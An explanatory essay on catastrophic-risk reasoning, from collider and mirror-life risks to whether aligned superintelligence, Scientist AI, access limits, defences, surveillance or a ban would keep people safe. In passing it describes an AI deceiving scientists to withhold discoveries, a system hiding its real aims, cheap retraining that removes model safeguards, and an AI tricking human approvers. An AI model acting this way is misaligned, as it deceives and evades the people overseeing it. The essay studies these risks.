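Kent presents 100,000 deaths as an upper limit on the expected toll, not an estimate of it, and he says that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. RHIC and later colliders have operated without a catastrophe, which is evidence against a large risk but almost no evidence about a risk of 1 in 100,000. Kent's criticism refutes the claim that the limits alone were reassuring, so the case for safety rests mainly on the theoretical arguments, and it matters how likely those are to be wrong.

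### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the risk if the report's argument is sound. Ord and colleagues point out that the argument might also be wrong. Their formula gives the total risk, $R$, as

$$R = (1-e)\,r + e\,w$$

Here $r$ is the risk calculated in the report, $e$ is the chance that the report's argument is wrong, and $w$ is the risk of catastrophe if it is wrong. The first term covers the case where the argument is right, and the second covers the case where it is wrong.

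Suppose the risk of catastrophe given in the report is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious error, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of error then adds a risk of one in ten million, which makes the total risk about 100 times the reported figure. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 800.

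The result depends heavily on the risk that remains if the argument fails:

| Risk if the argument is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The risk that remains if a safety proof is wrong is the hardest number to estimate. An error in a proof that strangelets are safe would not mean that strangelets exist. The estimated risk would go back to whatever seemed reasonable without the proof, and all five conditions would still have to hold. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody should assume this remaining risk is tiny, and that experts should justify the figure they choose.

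A study of how often published arguments are wrong estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most physics arguments may be more reliable, but one important argument for the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error.

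A safety argument can be wrong in its calculations, its model or its theory. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of Castle Bravo had an incomplete model, and Kelvin lacked part of the theory.

The case for RHIC's safety also had a flaw, which nobody corrected until the collider had been running for five years. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are safe, because nobody would be alive to notice if they had destroyed it. After correcting for this, they put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

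One objection is that an error could mean the risk is lower than the report claims. Ord and colleagues answer that a claimed risk of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Another objection is that, by their reasoning, nobody should drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is safe. They reply that dropping a pencil is no more likely to cause disaster than holding on to it, because there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world.

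Independent arguments can reduce the risk of error. When people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous tiny black holes, physicists gave three arguments that it was safe. The black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If the black holes were stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and their errors were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But these arguments all rely on some of the same physics, so they reduce the risk by less than that.

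Extremely small probability estimates deserve suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a CERN physicist spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. A theory can predict a figure that small, but no one can be that sure of having used the theory correctly. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent called even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the aim is to rule out the end of the world.

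### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science about mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

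The immune system recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so it might fail to respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. Most food would have the wrong handedness for it, but it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. The scientists concluded that such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop it. They recommended that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe.

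Some of the scientists, including the biologist Katarzyna Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells themselves. The goal had seemed attractive because mirror molecules break down slowly in the body and might make long-lasting drugs. The scientists supported continued work on these molecules and thought a whole mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, which nobody has yet built. Researchers agree more about the cells than about the steps towards them. One dispute concerns a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It would help chemists make mirror drugs but would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

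Mirror life is a predicted danger that people can still prevent. It could become impossible to stop soon after a release, because nobody could collect all the bacteria once they had begun to multiply outdoors. Physicists could test how lithium-7 reacts by firing neutrons at a small sample, but no small experiment could safely show how a mirror bacterium would spread through the world's soil and oceans.

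The warning might also be wrong, since nobody has tested a mirror bacterium against a real immune system, and it might starve outside the laboratory. But heeding a mistaken warning would mean losing some research, while wrongly ignoring it could do enormous harm. The scientists could raise the alarm early because the last steps were so difficult, and there would not be years for discussion if someone could put a discovery to use in an afternoon.

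### Physics beyond quantum theory

Kent has since turned from the dangers of physics experiments to how new physics could transform AI. He argues that humans should look for physics beyond quantum theory before machines find it.

He has several reasons for thinking that quantum theory is incomplete. It predicts the results of measurements extremely well but does not define what counts as a measurement. Nobody has shown that gravity follows quantum rules. Kent also thinks that consciousness may affect matter through laws that physicists have not discovered. He gives his credences, or degrees of belief, in several possibilities:

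| Possibility | Kent's credence |
|---|---|
| Laws that steer the universe towards some histories rather than others | 25% |
| Gravity that is not quantum | 25% |
| Measurements that reveal more than quantum theory allows | 10% |
| Such measurements make computing much more powerful, in theory | 4% |
| They do so in the medium term | 1% |
| New laws connected with consciousness | 20% |
| Such laws make computing much more powerful, in theory | 12% |
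| They do so in the medium term | 1% |

Finding an answer can be much harder for a computer than checking it. For example, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors of very large numbers fast enough to be practical. In some altered versions of quantum theory, a perfect computer could solve any problem of this kind almost as easily as it could check the answer. Kent thinks no real machine is likely to achieve the perfect control this requires. He suggests that a less extreme improvement is more plausible and might lead to much more powerful machine learning.

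He then supposes that people have about 30 years, and perhaps far fewer, before AI takes over fundamental physics. He expects few physics discoveries from that period to make a lasting difference unless they affect AI itself. If people can steer AI towards good ends at all, he thinks their best chance is while they are still designing it. He would therefore prefer people to make the discovery then, rather than leave it to machines that are redesigning themselves.

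Kent acknowledges that most physicists would give lower probabilities. His colleague Renato Renner has bet him 100 cases of wine to one that physics will not go beyond the standard theory of measurement by 2040. Kent would profit on average if the chance of physics doing so were above about 1%. His figures for consciousness are harder to defend. Together they imply a 60% chance that new laws of this kind, if they exist, would make computing much more powerful in theory, but he admits that he is still struggling even to sketch a satisfactory model of how consciousness could affect matter.

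Kent argues that credences a thousand times smaller than his could still justify the research, because the stakes are so high. He also warns that this reasoning risks "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous gain or loss dominates every decision. For example, a stranger could demand someone's wallet and promise a reward large enough to outweigh any doubt about the promise. Kent therefore wants researchers to compare his hypothesis with other speculative risks before they act on it, which is reasonable, but nobody has done this yet.

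Even if the credences are right, people should not necessarily search for the discovery. AI companies could use a discovery made by humans too, and more powerful machine learning might leave people less time to steer AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of disaster is 10% if AI makes the discovery, 4% if humans make it first, and 2% if nobody makes it. If AI is 90% likely to make the discovery when humans do not, the chance of disaster without a human search is 9.2%, so a successful search would reduce it. If AI is only 10% likely to make it, that chance is 2.8%, and a successful search would raise it to 4%. With these numbers, the search is worthwhile only if AI is more than 25% likely to make the discovery anyway.

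In 2003 Kent argued that scientists should agree on an acceptable risk well before a dangerous experiment and involve experts with no stake in it. By that standard, people should first study what much more powerful computing would do to AI and who would get to use it. His 2026 essay gives good reasons for that study but weaker ones for trying to make the discovery as soon as possible.

### Whether a discoverer would foresee the effects

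If a superintelligence made such a discovery, it might see the consequences much more clearly than people. Finding something new and predicting what it will do often take the same knowledge. Physicists were still designing the atomic bomb when Teller considered whether it might ignite the air, and some of the scientists who warned about mirror life were the ones who knew best how to build it. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at forecasting as well as at physics. It could check every isotope in a bomb's fuel, notice that nobody had measured one of them at the relevant energies, and ask for the measurement before the test.

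A machine more intelligent than humans could check its own work more thoroughly. A tired committee would struggle to check a safety argument with 30 steps, but such a machine could check each step in a thousand ways. If most nasty surprises, like the one at the Castle Bravo nuclear test, come from things that people could have predicted but did not, greater intelligence should prevent many of them.

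A discoverer needs to find only one thing that works, while someone who wants to foresee all its effects has to consider everything it might affect. The gene therapy company's system could find the rule about viral shells without any information about epidemics, terrorists or academic publishing. Narrow AI systems already work this way. For example, the program that designed gravitational-wave detectors searched for sensitivity and did not assess what else its designs might do. Machines may therefore make dangerous discoveries well before any of them is a superintelligence with good judgement about the consequences.

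A broadly capable mind would still lack facts that it had not measured. For example, reasoning about how lithium-7 reacts with neutrons is a poor substitute for testing it. The only general way to learn what some processes will do is to run them. In others, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every day, measurements a million times more accurate would extend the forecast by only 20 days.

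The effects of a discovery are harder to foresee when it involves new physics, because it shows that the old theory is wrong somewhere. Physicists already understood the forces involved when they calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the nitrogen in the air, so they could trust the result. Someone who had just made a measurement that contradicted quantum theory could not rely on that theory to predict whether the next experiment was safe, and would not yet have a tested replacement.

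Many effects also depend on what others decide to do. A superintelligence might predict how people would use a new drug, but it could not reliably predict every move of a rival as intelligent as itself, just as nobody could predict all of Deep Blue's moves without playing chess as well as it did. Superintelligences working for competing companies might each understand their own discoveries but fail to foresee how the others would use them.

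A more able mind would probably foresee the direct physical effects of its discoveries better than people would, especially where it could test them on a small scale first. There is much less reason to trust its forecasts about untested physics, or about what competing people and machines will do. It could still be safe by recognising gaps in its knowledge and waiting. But a mind that waits may lose ground to a rival that doesn't, and making more discoveries can cancel out the benefit of better judgement. If people misjudge one discovery in 1,000 and make 1,000 of them, they should expect one serious surprise. A machine that misjudged only one in a million should expect the same number if it made a million discoveries, which might take it only a few years.

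## Whether aligned systems would be enough, and what else is proposed

Nielsen argues that people would not be safe even if developers solved every problem of alignment and oversight, so that each AI system did what its users intended and refused the requests its developers considered dangerous. He compares building a powerful aligned AI system to making matches "safe". Fire safety comes from building materials, alarms and institutions, not from the design of matches.

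He uses "technical alignment" for work on the AI system itself and "external alignment" for making the world outside it safe. External alignment has historically been slower and more expensive, and companies have less reason to pay for it. One of his examples is the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety. The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped found them in the 1950s, and they helped bring about nuclear treaties.

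### Nielsen's criticism of technical alignment

Nielsen points out that people can remove a system's safeguards. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an openly released language model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. This evidence is strongest for open models, because anyone can train them further. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can prevent outsiders from retraining it, unless someone steals it.

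Other developers may also build systems without the safeguards. Armed forces are unlikely to accept a system that withholds military knowledge, and some idealists object to any limit on the search for truth. Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build, because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear target, while people disagree about which truths a system should withhold. But an army that removed every refusal would still need technical alignment to make the system obey its orders. This supports Nielsen's point that the techniques behind "safe" systems also help people build less safe ones.

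He also argues that alignment work speeds up the adoption of AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Paul Christiano and others developed the method to make AI safer, and it made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots. ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build superintelligence.

Nielsen calls this kind of work market-supplied safety, because companies pay for it to please their customers. Markets supply safety well when customers notice the harm quickly. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Markets do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Nielsen expects many dangers of superintelligence to be of these kinds. He concludes that someone deciding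 what to work on should almost never choose alignment, which companies will pay for anyway, and should instead work on governance, defence or a slowdown.

Nielsen's claim about adoption is hard to test because nobody knows how the race would have gone without human feedback. The claim that companies will pay for alignment anyway is also doubtful for the hardest part of the problem, because customers who notice a rude chatbot might still be happy with a system that hid its real aims. Nielsen does agree that people need technical alignment. He compares it to a swimmer's arm strength, which is necessary but not enough to reach the Olympics.

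### Whether an aligned superintelligence would protect people

Defenders of alignment reply that a superintelligence could recognise dangerous research and decline to do it. People have sometimes foreseen dangerous technologies. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years before chemists discovered fission, and biologists warned about mirror life before anyone could make it. A superintelligence should be better at such forecasts. Its developers might give it a principle such as "do not develop technologies that human institutions cannot manage", and it could work on defences instead.

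Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* objects that such a machine would manage people instead of adding to their abilities. If it expected someone to use a discovery for mass murder, it would keep the discovery secret and might deceive scientists to stop them from making it themselves. It might let people believe they were in charge, like a parent who loses games to a child on purpose. The essay concludes that people would become the machine's pets.

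Developers could avoid the deception by requiring the machine to refuse openly, but an open refusal would also reveal information. If the machine helped with every question about viral shells except one, people would know which question to investigate. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

How well this reply works depends on how many superintelligences there are. Nielsen's colleague Steve Byrnes pointed out that if one system became more powerful than everything else, what happened to everyone would depend on its alignment. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only part of making that system safe, and that companies would already be supplying alignment. He thinks that many organisations will build superintelligence unless one of them achieves totalitarian dominance, and that some of their aims will conflict.

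Suppose 20 organisations each had a 95% chance of keeping dangerous research out of reach, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 would succeed would be 36%. However, the aligned systems might not need every other system to refuse. If they were more powerful than the others, they might detect a dangerous project and stop it, or develop a protection in time.

Defenders of alignment must therefore assume either that one trustworthy group controls the dominant system, or that aligned systems can protect everyone from the unaligned ones. The second assumption fails if there is a dominant recipe for ruin, which no defence can match. It also requires someone to give the aligned systems authority to intervene. Nielsen must assume that many groups will build these systems, that at least some of them will remove the safeguards, and that discoveries will outrun the defences. Nobody has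 shown that either side's assumptions are true.

### Systems that explain but do not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building "Scientist AI", a system with no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a doctor asked how likely a new gene therapy was to damage the liver, the system would give a probability and an explanation, but it would have no goal of making the therapy succeed. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to speed up science, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people build superintelligence more safely.

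Language models may pick up human drives from the writing they imitate, and their later training rewards answers people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design meant to avoid both problems. It would label most of the system's sources as claims that someone made, so "this drug is safe" might become "the manufacturer claimed in 2024 that this drug is safe". The system would then have to explain why the manufacturer said so, and the drug's safety would be only one possible explanation. Training would score the system on how well it explained a fixed set of data, never on what happened after people used its answers, so it would have no incentive to steer events.

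A separate check would block dangerous answers. If $p_1$ is the predicted probability of harm when the system gives an answer and $p_0$ is the probability when it does not, the check withholds the answer if

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of harm, and people choose the threshold $\alpha$. If an answer raised the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the odds would rise about tenfold and the left side would be about 2.3. Because the test measures relative change in the odds, a rise from 10% to 20% would give only about 0.8, even though the probability of harm increases by more.

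The check relies on the system's own predictions, which could be wrong. Bengio and colleagues argue that a disaster would usually require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a harmful plan could pass the check only if the system underestimated the danger on 20 separate questions, and the system made that mistake on one question in ten. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all 20 would be one in a hundred billion billion. A system with a hidden goal could make all 20 on purpose, but Bengio and colleagues argue that such systems are rare among the possible results of training and that nothing in the training rewards them.

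The paper's proof depends on assumptions about how training works. The paper also sets requirements for the program that labels the sources but does not supply a finished one. It covers only hidden goals, not errors caused by missing knowledge. A Scientist AI trained on everything physicists knew in early 1954 might have predicted, without any hidden goal, that Castle Bravo's lithium-7 would be inert.

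Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world. If customers trust its forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A forecast that the bank will survive can also come true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) warns that a predictor scored on what actually happens could choose whichever self-fulfilling answer suited it. The paper proposes reporting a set of answers instead of choosing one. Bengio and colleagues' training avoids that particular incentive because it uses only fixed data. Their 2025 proposal also suggests asking what would happen if the system did not exist or its answer had no effect. This removes the feedback, but it doesn't tell customers what will happen after they hear the forecast.

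*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a different objection, which is that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an AI agent to do it. The check could block that answer if it predicted the danger. But many customers want agents anyway, because agents can do work that a predictor can only describe. Bengio has since extended the design and believes an honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, critics worry that the design will arrive too late to matter because leading systems are improving so quickly.

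Scientist AI is mainly meant to address the problem of AI systems with wrong goals. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave out people who misuse an honest predictor. An honest answer about viral shells would still help someone design a deadly virus, and a tool that made science much faster would produce more such answers. The check could withhold them, but whoever controlled the system could turn the check off. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that a technical solution is not enough, because people could misuse even a safe method for political reasons. His organisation, LawZero, has therefore appointed a prominent board to oversee its work.

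### Limits on knowledge and access

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, would limit what a system knows and what it can do. His argument starts from a simple formula for a system's ability to affect the world:

$$\text{competence} = IKC + KC + C$$

$I$ is intelligence, $K$ is useful knowledge and $C$ is control, meaning the actions available to the system. Each is between 0 and 1. The first term covers new discoveries, the second covers following known procedures, and the third covers power used without much understanding, as when an ordinary person inherits a dictatorship.

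A brilliant system with $I=1$ but only $K=0.2$ and $C=0.1$ has a competence of $0.02+0.02+0.1=0.14$. Halving its intelligence lowers this to 0.13, while halving its control lowers it to 0.07. Halving control always halves competence, because every term in the formula contains $C$. The formula is a way to organise the argument rather than a measurement.

Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2. They could also limit which documents a system can retrieve, give it only the permissions it needs, and require independent approval for important actions. Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring someone to turn a physical key before a system can change a power grid. If an action needs three people's approval, a system that tricks only one of them still can't take it. The protection is weaker if the same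 false story would convince all three.

Luuk also argues, as Kelly did, that intelligence cannot speed up discovery indefinitely, because experiments take time. In his model, a researcher chooses one idea at a time to test. A fraction $r$ of the ideas are productive. With probability $\beta$ the researcher picks the best productive idea, and otherwise picks at random. The chance of picking a productive idea is therefore

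$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

If a tenth of the ideas are productive, a superintelligent researcher with $\beta=0.9$ succeeds 91% of the time and an ordinary one with $\beta=0.1$ succeeds 19% of the time. If each needs 100 successes and a test takes a week, the first needs about two years and the second about ten. Even a perfect researcher would need 100 weeks. The superintelligent researcher is about 4.8 times as fast as the ordinary one here, and could never be more than $0.9/0.1 = 9$ times as fast, however rare productive ideas became.

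Required approvals reduce the advantage further. If one agent needs 10 days for a project and another needs 100, a 30-day wait for permission brings their totals to 40 and 130 days, and the faster agent's advantage falls from 10 times to about three. In Luuk's simulations, required approvals reduced a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one in digital work from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

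The limit of nine times follows from how Luuk defines intelligence, since in his model a more intelligent researcher only chooses better ideas. In reality, such a researcher might also design an experiment that settled a hundred questions at once. The model also leaves out competition between developers. It still supports the more modest point that a mind cannot skip an experiment whose result it cannot work out in advance.

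One objection is that a superintelligence might work out the missing knowledge from what it already knows. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that it could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that even good reasoning about the physical world needs confirmation. Peter Higgs and others predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists did not detect it until 2012. Mathematics is an exception, but a theorem gives nobody physical power until someone builds something with it. Luuk also accepts that his argument is much weaker for purely digital work such as hacking, where a system can run tests very quickly. For that work, he relies on approvals the system cannot give itself.

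Limits on knowledge and access could reduce the danger from both a system with wrong goals and an obedient system serving a murderer. But the murderer might be able to do the final experiment himself. The limits would also hinder gene therapy companies, which need some of the same knowledge. If those companies keep it in their models, it will still be available there even if other developers leave it out of theirs.

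### Developing defences first

Another approach is to assume that dangerous knowledge will spread and to have protections ready. Bostrom calls this differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The order matters even if people will eventually invent everything they can. For example, he would speed up improvements in monitoring disease outbreaks and discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier access to nuclear bombs.

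Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues extended the principle in 2022 to include safer substitutes as well as defences. For instance, a company that could deliver genes without a virus would not need a rule about viral shells.

The aim is to develop defences sooner or delay misuse. AI could do either, but speeding up defence often speeds up misuse too. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which discusses giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, points out that both can use many of the same tools. A program that tests a hospital's network for weaknesses can help the hospital repair them or help a criminal exploit them. If the hospital gets the program six months before criminals do, it has a chance to finish the repairs first.

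It may not use that chance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that operators sometimes leave known faults in critical infrastructure for years or decades, because the equipment cannot stop for repairs or its maker has gone out of business. The paper also argues that attackers have the advantage in biology, since a virus copies itself while researchers are still developing a treatment.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence because it would have to work in every important field. With ten such fields and a 95% chance of an adequate defence in each, the chance of adequate defences in all ten would be about 60% if the fields were independent. Threatening to retaliate would not make up for a missing defence, because some attackers want to die or cannot be identified.

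Some defences do not have to target one particular threat, so they could protect people from a virus that nobody had predicted. Nielsen describes proposals for wearable devices that would detect dangers in the environment and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time. He also repeats a half-serious observation that laboratory space built to contain dangerous germs costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco. If biological disasters became common, people might pay to make all buildings much safer.

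Defence first is mainly a remedy for dangerous knowledge, though it would also leave a misaligned system with fewer weapons. It can be useful without working against every threat. A vaccine that arrives in time for one of two plagues still saves lives, and a delay may give people time to find a defence against the other. But better defences could not help against a dominant recipe for ruin, so people would have to prevent its discovery or use.

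### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considers more direct ways to prevent the use of destructive technology. One is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation, but he thinks halving it would lower the risk from easy mass destruction by only about 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether destroying civilisation with a new weapon would take one such person, a thousand or a million. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range, halving the number of such people covers only about 0.3 of a range. That lowers the risk by about 10% if there are three possible ranges and 5% if there are six.

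He therefore concludes that a general remedy would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Policing alone would not be enough, because one country that neglected it might allow a disaster.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, which contains cameras and microphones. AI systems examine the recordings and pass suspicious ones to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that, at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

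Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people. Suppose one person in a million is planning mass murder, which is 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. If the system caught all of them but accused one innocent person in 1,000, it would accuse eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might accept jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. To stay within that limit, the system could accuse at most one innocent person in 10,000.

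The strongest objection is the danger of tyranny. Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could protect a cruel government from rebellion and allow an intolerant majority to suppress everyone else. A world government would also have no rivals to show people that something better was possible. If the wrong group took control, it might stay in power forever, and a permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe. If the system reduced the chance of devastation from 10% to 1% but created a 10% chance of permanent tyranny, people who considered the two outcomes equally bad should reject it.

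Bostrom argues that the possibility of a vulnerable world is an additional reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and a stronger one the more likely the hypothesis is. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers. Waiting for a clear threat might leave too little time, because the system would take years to build and a new weapon might spread faster. Cold War governments knew about the danger of nuclear war for decades and still achieved only limited disarmament.

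Nielsen hopes better-designed surveillance can avoid some of the danger. He wants protections that rely on mathematics or physics instead of trust in officials. One idea uses a kind of encryption that lets a computer work on data without reading it. A company that makes DNA could then check a customer's order against a list of dangerous sequences without learning what the customer was making. This works where everyone has to go through a few points, such as DNA suppliers, but it would not help against a weapon made from glass, metal and a battery.

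Policing and global governance are meant to protect against dangerous knowledge, but they could increase the danger from AI systems with the wrong goals. The High-tech Panopticon depends on AI systems to watch everyone. If those systems were misaligned, people would have given them the power that alignment researchers worry about.

### Slowing or forbidding superintelligence

Not building superintelligence would avoid both the risk that it pursues the wrong goals and the risk that it makes dangerous discoveries. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that calls for a prohibition on developing it, at least until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

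These conditions address the danger of a machine having the wrong goals better than the danger of what it might discover. Scientists might agree that a machine was under control and still not know what it would discover. "Safely" could cover those discoveries too, but the statement includes no method for judging them. Because it is a call for action rather than a draft law, it also leaves out who would inspect data centres or punish violations.

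Bostrom thinks that stopping technological development altogether would be unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he supports giving up particular dangerous lines of research. A ban on superintelligence would be narrow in this sense, since researchers could still use weaker AI to design drugs, or to look for the new physics that Kent wants people to find before machines do. It would still be much broader than a ban on one way of enriching uranium, because superintelligence might help with almost everything.

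The case against slowing down starts with the benefits people would lose. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence would prevent, say, a tenth of these deaths, a ten-year ban would result in 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. Reducing the chance that superintelligence kills all eight billion people by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, so the ban would be worthwhile if it permanently reduced that chance by more than 0.75 points. If people did nothing to reduce the risk during those ten years and then took it anyway, they would have lost the benefits for nothing.

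Opponents also argue that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. Bostrom makes a similar point about other technologies, arguing that one cautious group achieves little if many incautious ones follow it. Luuk objects to limiting a system's intelligence. If the system improves very quickly, its operators will not be able to limit it in time. If it improves slowly, they will also have time to restrict its knowledge and access, which he thinks would be more effective.

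A ban that took effect before anyone built such a system would avoid the first half of this dilemma. It would still need to cover every capable developer, so it would require some of the global governance that Bostrom describes. Enforcement would be easiest at the start. Nielsen expects the first superintelligence to be extremely expensive, and governments can find large data centres more easily than one person with a laptop. They might therefore need to watch only a few companies and countries at first. But Nielsen also expects the cost to fall once a superintelligence exists, and if it kept falling, governments would eventually have to watch almost everyone.
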